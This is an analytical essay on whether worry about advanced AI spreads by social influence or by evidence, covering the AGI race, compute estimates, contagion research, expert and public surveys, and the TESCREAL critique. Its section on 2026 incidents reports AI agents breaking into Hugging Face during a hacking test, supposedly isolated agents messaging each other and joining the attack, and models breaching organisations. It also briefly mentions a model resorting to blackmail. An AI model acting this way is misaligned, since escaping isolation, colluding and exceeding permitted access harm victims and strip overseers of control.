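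But these companies were already anxious about one another. In June 2019, nearly a year before GPT-3, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google. His engineers had needed six months to train a language model like one Google had published, because their computing systems weren't good enough. Scott was arguing for an investment in OpenAI, so his email doesn't show what Microsoft would have done in a world without AGI companies. But the rival he feared was Google, and Microsoft would have had that reason to build larger models even without OpenAI to invest in.

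The large companies weren't always careful either. Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had taught it to post racist remarks. Meta withdrew Galactica after three days. A race among these firms would probably have been slower, because none of them was in such a hurry to reach AGI, but they wouldn't necessarily have tested their products better.

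One commenter under Ngo's post suggested that without the safety community, there might be no chief executive of a leading AI company on record as saying that the technology could kill everyone. People who warned politicians about the danger would then look like total outsiders, and the companies might also campaign against them. The executives' warnings have made the risk easier to discuss, but Landau-Taylor could reply that the warnings have also made AI sound more valuable, and that they came from people who went on building it.

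The comparison with big companies leaves out what the safety researchers would otherwise have done with their time. If capabilities are easier to advance than alignment, as some commenters suggest, greater progress on capabilities doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. One participant compared the current state of alignment with two alternatives. Without the safety community, alignment would probably be worse at each level of capability, since hardly anyone else was working on it. But it would plausibly be better if the same people had stayed out of the AGI companies and worked on problems with less commercial value. Ngo's case is much stronger under the second comparison, though the people he criticises could answer that staying out would have given them no say in what the companies built.

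### How many years it might have gained

Computing power offers a rough way to turn these episodes into time. If the computing used to train leading models grows by a factor g each year, and somebody's efforts leave it k times higher than it would otherwise have been, then progress has come forward by ln k / ln g years. Here are some cases, with differences in growth converted to years at the slower rate:

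| What changed | Resulting gap in compute | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| One tenfold jump, with fivefold yearly growth afterwards | 10-fold | 1.4 years |
| One tenfold jump, with threefold yearly growth afterwards | 10-fold | 2.1 years |
| Fivefold instead of fourfold growth for six years | 3.8-fold | 1.0 year |
| 4.5-fold instead of threefold growth for three years | 3.4-fold | 1.1 years |
| 4.5-fold instead of twofold growth for three years | 11.4-fold | 3.5 years |

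GPT-3 is close to the first case. It used about 9.5 times as much computing as Google's model of the previous autumn, which equals a year and a half of growth at 4.5-fold a year. That overstates Amodei's effect, because some of the increase would have happened anyway in the months between the two models, and part of the lead seems to have worn off. In April 2022 Google published PaLM, which used about eight times as much computing as GPT-3. If GPT-3 had permanently moved the whole field forward, 4.5-fold annual growth would have implied about 18 times as much.

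The reader who estimated the community's total effect at two to four years at most was therefore allowing for a large effect. At 4.5-fold growth a year, two years means a 20-fold difference in computing, and four years means 410-fold. The scaling of GPT-3 can't account for that by itself. The founding of three companies and the launch of ChatGPT might, but only if nobody else would have done something similar soon afterwards.

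These calculations leave out better algorithms, which let people get the same performance from less computing. RLHF would count among these. OpenAI's raters judged how well InstructGPT and a model a hundred times its size followed instructions. A small model that answers politely and to the point can beat a large one that rambles, even if the small model knows much less. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the two as equally capable, which would make RLHF worth about three years of growth in computing.

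Investors' attention, which ChatGPT probably affected most, is missing too. Training compute didn't grow noticeably faster after 2022 than before. But each year's increase costs far more than the last, so the old rate could continue only if investors kept agreeing to spend much more, and ChatGPT gave them a reason to. How much progress this gained depends heavily on what they would have done without ChatGPT, as the last two rows of the table show. Three years of the boom gained about one year of progress if growth would otherwise have slowed to threefold a year, and three and a half years if it would have slowed to twofold.

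The dispute about METR is also about attention. Ngo thinks Barnes underestimates how much METR is speeding up AI. He argues that people who think for themselves about advanced AI describe what comes next, and others follow. A commenter answered that this was a bigger danger when few people in machine learning took AGI seriously. Safety researchers were a large share of those who did, the commenter argued, and so helped create the AGI companies. Now that the idea is widespread, each additional person who adopts it should make less difference. Ngo replied that most researchers who now talk about AGI do so because it has become acceptable, and that they still don't take recursive self-improvement seriously. He thinks Anthropic caught up with its rivals partly because its staff do take it seriously.

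METR's chart came too late to have started the spending. METR published it in March 2025, after the four largest technology companies had announced plans to spend more than $300 billion that year. The chart may still have influenced what companies tried to build, by giving them a public score for how well AI systems complete long tasks alone. Spending totals wouldn't show that influence.

Rivalry is the hardest omission to correct, because each company's effort changes what the others do. When OpenAI trains a larger model, Google responds, and OpenAI must go further to stay ahead. Adding up each company's contribution would miss this and could also count the same progress twice. A safety researcher who helped one company catch up may have added little to the most advanced system but made every competitor hurry. For example, Irving's warning to DeepMind that it was falling behind gave OpenAI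 another competitor to worry about, though it did not make OpenAI's next model any larger.

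## Whether concern about advanced AI spreads by social influence

Members of the AI safety community gave social explanations of its fears years before Ngo wrote about a memeplex. In her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", Jessica Taylor, who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute, argued that money and status push people towards early estimates of when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects AGI soon can ask for more money to build it or make it safe, so early estimates attract funding whether or not good evidence supports them.

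One of her historical cases was Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort begun in 1982 to build intelligent computers, which mostly failed. The project still frightened Americans. In 1992 the *New York Times* reported that some American computer scientists privately thought colleagues had exaggerated the threat to get government money. The Pentagon's AI programme of the 1980s was partly a response to Japan, so exaggeration had helped create military demand for AI long before there was an AI safety community.

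Taylor also objected to secrecy. She described an organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years but withheld many of its reasons because they might help somebody build it sooner. A colleague of hers called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it. Taylor didn't think most people involved were consciously lying, but she thought the field punished doubt. Researchers told the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of the prevailing methods, to propose something better. If critics have to propose their own route to AGI, each criticism the field accepts comes with a new reason to expect AGI soon.

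The blogger Scott Alexander replied that she could have written an equally compelling essay about bias towards late dates. He said that most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked at nonprofits, and that many of the people she criticised were professors. Another commenter said that researchers who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after hype, had good reason to sound cautious. Zachary Lipton, whom she had quoted criticising Marcus, wrote that he was considerably more sceptical about near-term AGI than Marcus. Six years later, one participant admitted to having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects and wrote that the boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right about the direction.

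Valentine had worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops for the community. In "Here's the exit" (2022), he compared dread of AI to an addiction. He thought that thinking intensely about the end of the world covers up an older pain that is hard to bear. The thinking becomes a habit, and the person's alarm sets off alarm in others. Valentine said he wasn't denying that AI was dangerous. But he argued that if a person's body is preparing for an emergency when their survival doesn't depend on anything they do in the next few minutes, they aren't seeing the situation accurately.

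One reader replied with the example of a prisoner in a locked room who will die of thirst in a few days and knows that the door opens with a five-digit code. Trying all 100,000 codes at one a second takes almost 28 hours, so no particular minute matters much, but the danger is real. Another reader replied that a pounding heart wouldn't help the prisoner work through the codes. Both were right, because Valentine's test is about whether panic is useful, and a person can panic about a real danger.

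Ngo joined that discussion too. He agreed that decisions driven by deep fear often turn out badly, a view close to his later advice to panic less about short timelines. But he objected to the choice between leaving the "game" and staying in it. He said people have always done good work while still coming to terms with their emotions.

Two other readers said Valentine's description didn't fit them at all, including one who thought AGI would probably wipe out humanity. A third said it described how they used to live, but they still thought AI might kill everyone. Another reported that their friends competed to be the most worried, because being more worried seemed to prove they were smarter. This is the best description of contagion in the thread, though it is one person's impression of their friends.

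Another reader found it suspicious that the people most afraid of AGI were also the most afraid of not building it. Someone replied that in the Second World War, people who believed the atomic bomb would work had reason both to fear it and to want to build it first. One belief about how powerful a technology will be can produce both attitudes, without either spreading from person to person.

### The culture of a field

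Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the AI safety community from outside. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024) uses the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina's term "epistemic culture" for the habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to accept. The qualitative study examines online forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. It concludes that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

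Concern about advanced AI could spread through a community's forecasts and career advice. A forecast that AGI is near gives a student a reason to change careers, a career adviser directs the student to the forum where the forecast appeared, and a few years later the student publishes another forecast there. Funding can also help the concern spread. Ahmed and colleagues describe how Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund expanded the community and its influence in 2022, and how the community continued to do well after the fund collapsed.

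The study wasn't designed to measure how many people this process persuades. It deliberately leaves other communities that worry about AI, such as the "AI ethics" community, largely unexplored, and it doesn't compare members with similar people who never joined. Its opening example shows why that comparison is needed. An imaginary computer science student, already interested in the ethical consequences of technology and looking for like-minded people, joins a group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and takes a job at a technology company. Some of what looks like the group's influence may have been there before she joined.

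Having an epistemic culture isn't a sign of error, since Knorr Cetina developed the idea by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists. It matters more whether the culture lets members hear that they are wrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, safety researchers escaped academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is review by people who don't share the author's friends or funders. The community does sometimes reward disagreement, though. Open Philanthropy gave one of the top prizes in its 2023 essay contest on AI to a paper arguing that financial markets aren't pricing in transformative AI within 30 years.

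### Why worried friends don't prove contagion

Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas begin *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2011) with the question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? You might jump because your friend inspired you. You might be friends because you both like jumping off bridges, or because you met through another hobby that attracts thrill-seekers. Or the bridge might be collapsing. Someone who sees only that both friends jumped can't tell which explanation is right.

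All of these explanations could apply to worry about AI, and a hypothetical example shows how misleading the pattern can be. Suppose 100 people never influence each other. Half of them have some trait, perhaps a habit of taking abstract arguments seriously, that leads 60 per cent of them to worry about AI, compared with 10 per cent of the other half. This gives 30 worried people with the trait and 5 without it. Everyone has the same number of friends, and in 90 per cent of friendships both people have the trait or both lack it.

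A worried person has the trait with probability 30/35, or about 86 per cent. A randomly chosen friend of that person then has it with probability 0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.1, or about 79 per cent, and worries with probability 0.79 × 0.6 + 0.21 × 0.1, or 49 per cent. For an unworried person, the same steps give 27 per cent. The gap depends on how strongly people stick to their own kind:

| Friendships within the same group | Friends of the worried who worry | Friends of the unworried who worry |
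|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 35% |
| 70% | 42% | 31% |
| 90% | 49% | 27% |
| 100% | 53% | 25% |

An observer who could see the trait could solve the problem by comparing people who share it. When 90 per cent of friendships are inside the group, 55 per cent of the friends of people with the trait are worried, whether or not those people are worried themselves. But nobody has a complete list of the traits that lead people to worry about AI, and some of them, such as trust in one's own reasoning, are hard to measure.

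Following people over time doesn't necessarily show whether concern spread between them. Suppose everyone with the trait is watching AI improve, and some notice its importance in January and others in June. Those who start worrying in January will have many friends who start in June, as though the worry had spread. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used friendships recorded over 32 years to argue in 2007 that obesity spreads between friends. Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher then applied similar methods to teenagers and found that acne, headaches and even height also seemed contagious.

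Shalizi and Thomas also describe the opposite mistake. If people mostly talk to others like themselves, an opinion that spreads by pure chance can become common in one group and rare in another. A researcher who finds that the group's shared trait predicts the opinion might wrongly conclude that the trait caused it. So if programmers worry about AI more than historians do, their technical knowledge isn't necessarily the reason.

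In *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (2009), Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan studied how a mobile service spread among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger. They compared people whose friends had adopted the service with very similar people whose friends hadn't. They found that earlier methods had overestimated the influence of friends by 300 to 700 per cent, and that homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends, explained more than half of what had looked like contagion.

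Adopting a phone service is very different from coming to fear AI, so the percentage doesn't carry over. People discuss frightening ideas more than phone services, so influence could be larger for AI. Some influence also remained in the Yahoo data after the correction. Still, the result is a reason to distrust estimates, based only on observing the group houses and shared offices of Berkeley, of how much of the worry there people picked up from each other.

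### What surveys of experts show

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, describes something close to a test of contagion. In 2023 the institute brought together 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical, to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed. The concerned participants were experts in the field, and the sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. By the end, neither group had moved much towards the other. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

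If worry about AI passed easily from person to person, two months of close discussion should have spread some of it. But the arguments didn't persuade participants either, so the result is equally hard to explain for people who think the evidence is compelling and people who think the fear is contagious. The institute had picked participants who already had firm views, and they met to analyse a disagreement rather than to make friends, so they were probably harder to influence than a first-year student looking for a purpose.

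The two groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they identified was a finding by METR or a similar organisation that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even this would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups. Much of the dispute was about timing, since the groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. Over that period, the sceptics put the chance of AI doing severe harm to humanity at 30 per cent and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent.

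The institute now surveys a larger panel repeatedly. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition is demanding, since AGI has to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. These dates are much later than those that circulate in the AI safety community, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If so, experts are responding too slowly to the evidence, which doesn't look like panic. However, the survey measures expectations about AI more directly than fear of it.

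AI Impacts, a research group close to the safety community, has surveyed published AI researchers several times. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals, about 15 per cent of those they contacted. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The median in their 2016 survey, with 352 respondents, was also 5 per cent. Between the two surveys, the safety community grew enormously and ChatGPT appeared. The researchers' median date for AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year.

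A flat median is evidence against the idea that fear spread widely through the profession, but it is imperfect because different people answered each time and the 2023 survey drew on more conferences. The answers also depend on wording. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and others how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but the median answer was 5 per cent for the first and 10 per cent for the second.

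For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their concerns and their familiarity with AI safety ideas. Field found two broad outlooks, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue many of the same things, such as money and not being switched off. The least concerned experts also tended to be the least familiar with AI safety ideas.

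Safety researchers may take this to mean that ignorance causes complacency. Someone who believes in contagion can say that people who spend time with safety researchers pick up both their vocabulary and their fears. Or people who are already worried may read about what worries them. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right, and 111 people are too few to compare many subgroups.

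### What the public thinks

Most Americans have never met an AI safety researcher, but many are uneasy about AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 per cent in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. It then stayed almost level and was 50 per cent in June 2025. In a separate comparison published that year, 51 per cent of the public were mainly concerned, but only 15 per cent of the AI experts Pew surveyed were. Being close to AI research evidently doesn't make people worry in this general sense.

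Concern about "daily life" includes jobs, privacy and cheating at school. YouGov has asked specifically about AI ending the human race, and found that 46 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023 and 43 per cent in June 2025. People can say they are somewhat concerned without much thought, so these figures probably overstate how many are afraid enough to change careers. But the figures didn't rise over those two years, even though the safety community's warnings got far more attention.

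Hollywood films, which are also a form of social influence, may have done more than the AI safety community to acquaint people with the danger of AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The AI people have been right a lot* pointed out that *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968, *The Terminator* in 1984 and *The Matrix* in 1999. The commenter thought the Pope and the United Nations might have made the same statements about AI even if the safety community had never existed.

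Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in which 10,800 participants were randomly assigned news headlines to read. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, without making them less concerned about present harms. Because the headlines were assigned at random, homophily can't explain the difference. But headlines also contain information, so people may have been responding to that rather than to social influence. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions soon after people read the headlines, so the effect may have faded by the following week.

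### People who worried before there was a community

The AI safety community can't be the only source of fear about advanced AI if people reached the same fear without contact with it. The usual examples are three mathematicians who wrote before most of the community's founders were born. In a lecture in about 1951, Alan Turing said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people might not be able to intervene in time to stop a fast machine, so they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they wanted. In 1965, I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

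The early warnings from Norbert Wiener, Alan Turing and I. J. Good weren't independent of one another. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Wiener's warning that as machines improve, the catastrophe "of the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". The quotation omits Wiener's attribution of this catastrophe to Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist whose *Erewhon* describes a country that destroyed its machines for fear of being ruled by them. Turing's sentence about machines taking control also refers to *Erewhon*. Good worked with Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park, where they talked about thinking machines, and he later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*. Someone who learned to fear computers from that film may have got the idea indirectly from the same small group.

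Good is also a poor example of early worry. His 1965 paper began by claiming that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that by 1998 Good suspected "survival" should be replaced with "extinction". Other pioneers weren't worried, so anyone who lists only Turing, Wiener and Good is choosing the ones who sound most like modern safety researchers. Wiener had used Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which learned to beat Samuel, as an example of a machine going beyond its designer's understanding. Samuel replied in *Science* that a machine has no will and does only what people have instructed it to do.

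Their example shows that able people could come to this worry by thinking about machines, with little more than a novel and some mathematics. Nobody was paying them to worry or offering them a community to join. Their example is much weaker evidence about why a particular graduate worries in 2026, because the graduate probably learned the argument from the modern community, which learned much of it from Good.

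Late converts give better evidence about the present, because they had often heard the argument before they accepted it. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers behind AlexNet, met Nick Bostrom at an AI conference in 2015. According to the *New Yorker*, Hinton expected AI of the kind Bostrom feared no sooner than 2070. He was already pessimistic about what governments would do with it, but he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was too sweet. In 2023 he left Google to warn people about AI. He said he no longer believed that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Language models had become surprisingly capable, and he had realised that many copies of a digital model can share whatever each one learns, which people can't do.

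Hinton had known the argument for at least eight years before he changed his mind. In that time it was mainly the systems that changed, as one would expect if he was responding to evidence. But other people were also changing their minds that spring, so the timing doesn't rule out social influence. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models about a month before Hinton resigned. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the award, had worked in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s. He knew both men well and followed the same research, but neither his close contact with them nor the evidence that had convinced them changed his mind.

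### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, people outside the community had new incidents to react to. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

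These incidents were evidence that anyone could consider, and the victim of the main one was the first to report it. But most people needed someone to tell them what it meant. Readers who know the arguments about loss of control see hundreds of agents cooperating without permission as an early form of the danger, while others see a serious computer break-in that calls for better security. METR and Redwood Research, which both belong to the safety community, wrote two of the main reports, so people often encountered the evidence and the community's influence together.

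Concern outside the community does seem to have grown. The jump David Shor found in AI's importance to American voters came in September, about two months after the break-in. Around the same time, Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. If the break-in itself had alarmed voters, the rise should have begun in July. The delay suggests that what other people said about AI mattered too, though some of them were speaking because of the break-in.

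Shor measured how important voters considered the issue, and an issue can become more important to voters who have worried about it for years. Mowshowitz called the September shift a "preference cascade", which is consistent with this possibility. The economist Timur Kuran used the idea to explain why revolutions surprise people. Many citizens privately oppose a government but keep quiet because everyone else seems content. When a few speak up, others find it safer to join them, and public opinion appears to change overnight even though few people have changed their minds.

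Social influence had probably been hiding some of the concern about AI. In an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported it, compared with only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky uses the experiment to argue that people hold back for fear of looking foolish, and that no event will make it respectable for everyone to react to AGI at the same moment. The two unpopular teams at DeepMind in 2018 had some experience of this social pressure. People who say that social pressure inflates concern about AI should therefore also count the concern it suppressed, and in mainstream computer science before 2022 the suppression may well have been the larger effect.

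The reasons for politicians' concern are harder to determine. Senator Josh Hawley, who is outside the community, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in response to the Hugging Face attack in September. But he had been holding hearings on the dangers of AI since 2023, so the attack gave him an occasion to act and may not have changed his views.

Employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026. Signing a public letter can harm a career, so a letter like this can show that some employees are concerned and willing to say so publicly. It can't show how they came to be concerned, because three different causes would produce the same signatures. Employees see the best evidence, including unreleased systems, but they also spend their days with other worried people, and several companies recruited from the safety community in the first place.

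Employees may also sign a letter because of pressure from colleagues. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought Sam Altman back. The letter circulated within days, while employees could see who had signed and a share sale that would have made many of them rich was in doubt. The signatures were therefore probably not 700 independent judgments of Altman's honesty. The 2026 letter is hard to interpret without knowing how many employees had the chance to sign it, who asked them, and what those who refused believed.

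### How to separate evidence from influence

A study could separate social influence from people's tendency to seek like-minded company by assigning contacts at random. Bruce Sacerdote studied first-year roommates at Dartmouth College, which assigned rooms more or less at random. In *Peer Effects with Random Assignment* (2001), he found that roommates affected each other's grades and decisions to join fraternities, but not each other's choice of major. By analogy, contact with worried people might lead someone to attend AI safety meetings without changing what they believe about AI.

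AI safety courses would be a good place to test whether concern about AI spreads by social influence, because popular ones turn applicants away. The organisers could choose among qualified applicants by lottery, then follow both those admitted and those turned away. Applicants will be more interested in AI than other people are, but the lottery would spread that interest evenly between the two groups.

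This would measure the effect of the whole course, including its reading. To separate the reading from the company, researchers could divide applicants at random into four groups:

1. One group studies test results and incident reports alone, along with the best sceptical replies.
2. Another spends the same number of hours with worried people, who discuss their work and lives but give no arguments about the danger.
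3. A third gets both.
4. The last gets neither until the study is over.

If concern comes mainly from evidence, the first group should become about as worried as the third, and the second should hardly change. If it comes mainly from social influence, the second group should become more worried without having learned anything new about AI. Besides the probability of extinction, the researchers should ask for probabilities of events that will happen or not within a year or two, so that they can check whether the people who became more worried also became more accurate. They should ask again a year later, when the participants have gone back to their old friends.

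Such a study would need many people. If 35 per cent of applicants would be worried anyway, it would need about 370 people on each side of the comparison to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 45 per cent. Detecting a rise to 40 per cent would take about 1,470 on each side. The actual numbers would be higher because members of the same discussion group influence each other. Few courses could recruit that many people in one year, but several could pool their results.

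The second group is the hardest to run, since worried people asked to spend weeks with newcomers will want to explain why they are worried. A further experiment could test the effect of such explanations by telling half the participants only that a respected researcher is worried and giving the other half the researcher's reasons as well. If the reasons made no difference, participants would be deferring to the researcher. If they made a large difference, the worry would have spread through conversation but still depended on the argument. Some participants would also have to hear a deliberately bad argument, to test whether the argument's quality mattered.

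## Whether a social origin would discredit the concern

If somebody ran those experiments and found that people's concern about AGI depended far more on the people around them than on evidence, this would be an important discovery about people, but it would not change how dangerous AI is.

To get from that discovery to doubt about the danger, one needs a debunking argument, which goes like this:

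1. Some process, such as the wish to belong, caused people to believe that advanced AI is dangerous.
2. That process would have caused the belief whether or not it was true.
3. So the belief is unjustified.

The first premise is easy to overstate, because a belief can have different causes at different times. A student might go to her first AI safety meeting because she is lonely, then spend a year looking for mistakes in the arguments she heard there. If she would have left had she found the arguments to be bad, then they explain her belief, even though she first came out of loneliness.

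Whether someone would have come to worry about AI even if it were harmless depends on how one describes the process that led to the worry. Joining a group in Berkeley might well make people worry about harmless AI. Reading an argument and checking each step should do so less often. Both descriptions can fit the same person at the same time. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It is a long-standing problem for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs.

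The philosopher Roger White examined arguments of this kind in "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010) and concluded that facts about what caused a belief undermine it less than people assume. G. A. Cohen gave a well-known example. As a philosophy student at Oxford in the early 1960s, he learned to accept a sharp distinction between truths of meaning, such as that bachelors are unmarried, and truths of fact. Harvard students mostly rejected the distinction, and Cohen realised that he probably would have too if he had studied there.

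This is unsettling in large part because of the disagreement. Able people have considered the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion, which is a reason for doubt whatever caused either view. In the case of AI, everyone already knew about the disagreement. The camps spent two months failing to persuade each other, and a history of how each one formed adds little further reason for doubt.

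Even a successful debunking argument would not show that the concern is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is extremely dangerous, then learns that the AI safety community is worried. If the community would be equally likely to worry whether or not AI is dangerous, its worry is no evidence and she should stay at 10 per cent. If the chance of it worrying is 90 per cent when AI is dangerous and 60 per cent when it isn't, she should move to about 14 per cent. In either case, she would need some reason to think AI is safe before going below 10 per cent.

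People commit the genetic fallacy when they treat the origin of a belief as settling whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that he worked out the ring structure of benzene after a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable guide to chemistry, but other chemists could test his idea without relying on the dream.

### The ideologies behind AGI

The best-known argument from origins comes from a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the page where Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper, they ask how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. They attribute this to a group of overlapping movements whose initials spell "TESCREAL": transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings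 with technology, extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create new kinds of mind, and longtermists give great weight to effects on the far future.

Gebru and Torres trace the values behind much of the AGI project to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition in their paper's abstract, part of which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted. They argue that the tradition's racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, notes that they treat utopia and apocalypse as two aspects of the same idea and don't attribute these beliefs to everyone who works on AGI.

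Torres is not straightforwardly a sceptic about the danger. In *The possibility and risks of artificial general intelligence*, Torres (2019) wrote that failing to solve the problem of control before the first AGI could by default lead to "total human annihilation". Futurism's *Come For Us All* describes another article, in which Torres imagined a system that is told to bring about world peace and launches every nuclear weapon because there can be no war without people.

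Torres's doubts are about the people giving the warnings. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton and others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, argued that leading figures in AI who talk this way aren't really concerned about the fate of actual humans. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres advises readers to "look under the hood" when someone mentions existential risk. But even if Torres is right about their motives, their warnings may still be correct.

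Gebru came closer to the genetic fallacy when she responded to Yoshua Bengio's 2023 writing about "rogue AI." In a tweet that People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes, she said he had decided to align himself fully with the TESCREAL bundle and was prominently citing people like Nick Bostrom. The tweet identified Bengio's camp but did not address whether an AI system could go rogue.

The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy. It argues that if an origin in eugenics were enough to make someone a eugenicist, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be one. There is some historical link. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But Gebru and Torres also claim that the old prejudices persist, and that claim needs evidence about people today. The historical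 link may help explain such evidence, if any exists, but isn't a substitute for it.

Ozy Brennan makes a more useful objection in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, arguing that Torres mistakes people who share some premises for people who share a creed. Brennan imagines explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and in criticising rulers, but might miss everything they fight about. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen agree that AI will help decide the future, but Yudkowsky wants to halt research, while Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths.

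If the same ideas lead one man to fear AI and another to welcome it, those ideas alone can't explain the fear. Gebru and Torres could answer that they are explaining a belief both men share, that AGI would be enormously important. Brennan thinks the real dispute is over facts, because someone who expects AI to threaten extinction within 30 years will put AI first, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, whatever either thinks about the distant future.

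One argument in the paper doesn't depend on intellectual ancestry. Engineers can test whether a system built for a specific job does that job safely, but Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system as undefined as AGI. If they are right, this is a reason to worry more about building AGI, and many of the people they criticise would agree.

In "Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking" (2019), Amia Srinivasan considers the reply that people can be lucky in where their beliefs come from. Someone brought up to think slavery is wrong might have thought otherwise in another century, but few people would conclude that she doesn't know it is wrong. Srinivasan also points out that, besides testing whether an idea is true, a genealogy can draw attention to what the idea does, including whose power it supports. This suggests a better way to read Gebru and Torres, who complain that the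 AGI project concentrates power and that its leaders use the language of safety to escape accountability. Their complaint could be true even if the danger is real.

### The charge that doom is theology

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the three founders of Mechanize, compare the book's method to theology in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), but they say it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares as religious leaders. They object to the book's evidence rather than offering a social explanation for its views, and they could make the same objection if the book had no followers.

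According to Yudkowsky and Soares, training an AI system gives it preferences that its makers didn't choose and can't predict, much as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that the main chapter on this contains roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, and almost no research on real systems. They argue that no test people can run now could disprove a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence.

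Yudkowsky and Soares do list real cases in an online appendix, including an AI model that resorted to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human faults, since Hitler was a person. They also compare suspecting friendly AI systems of hiding their motives to suspecting a colleague who brings in homemade biscuits of trying to poison the office. Both are possible, they argue, but nobody should believe either without specific evidence.

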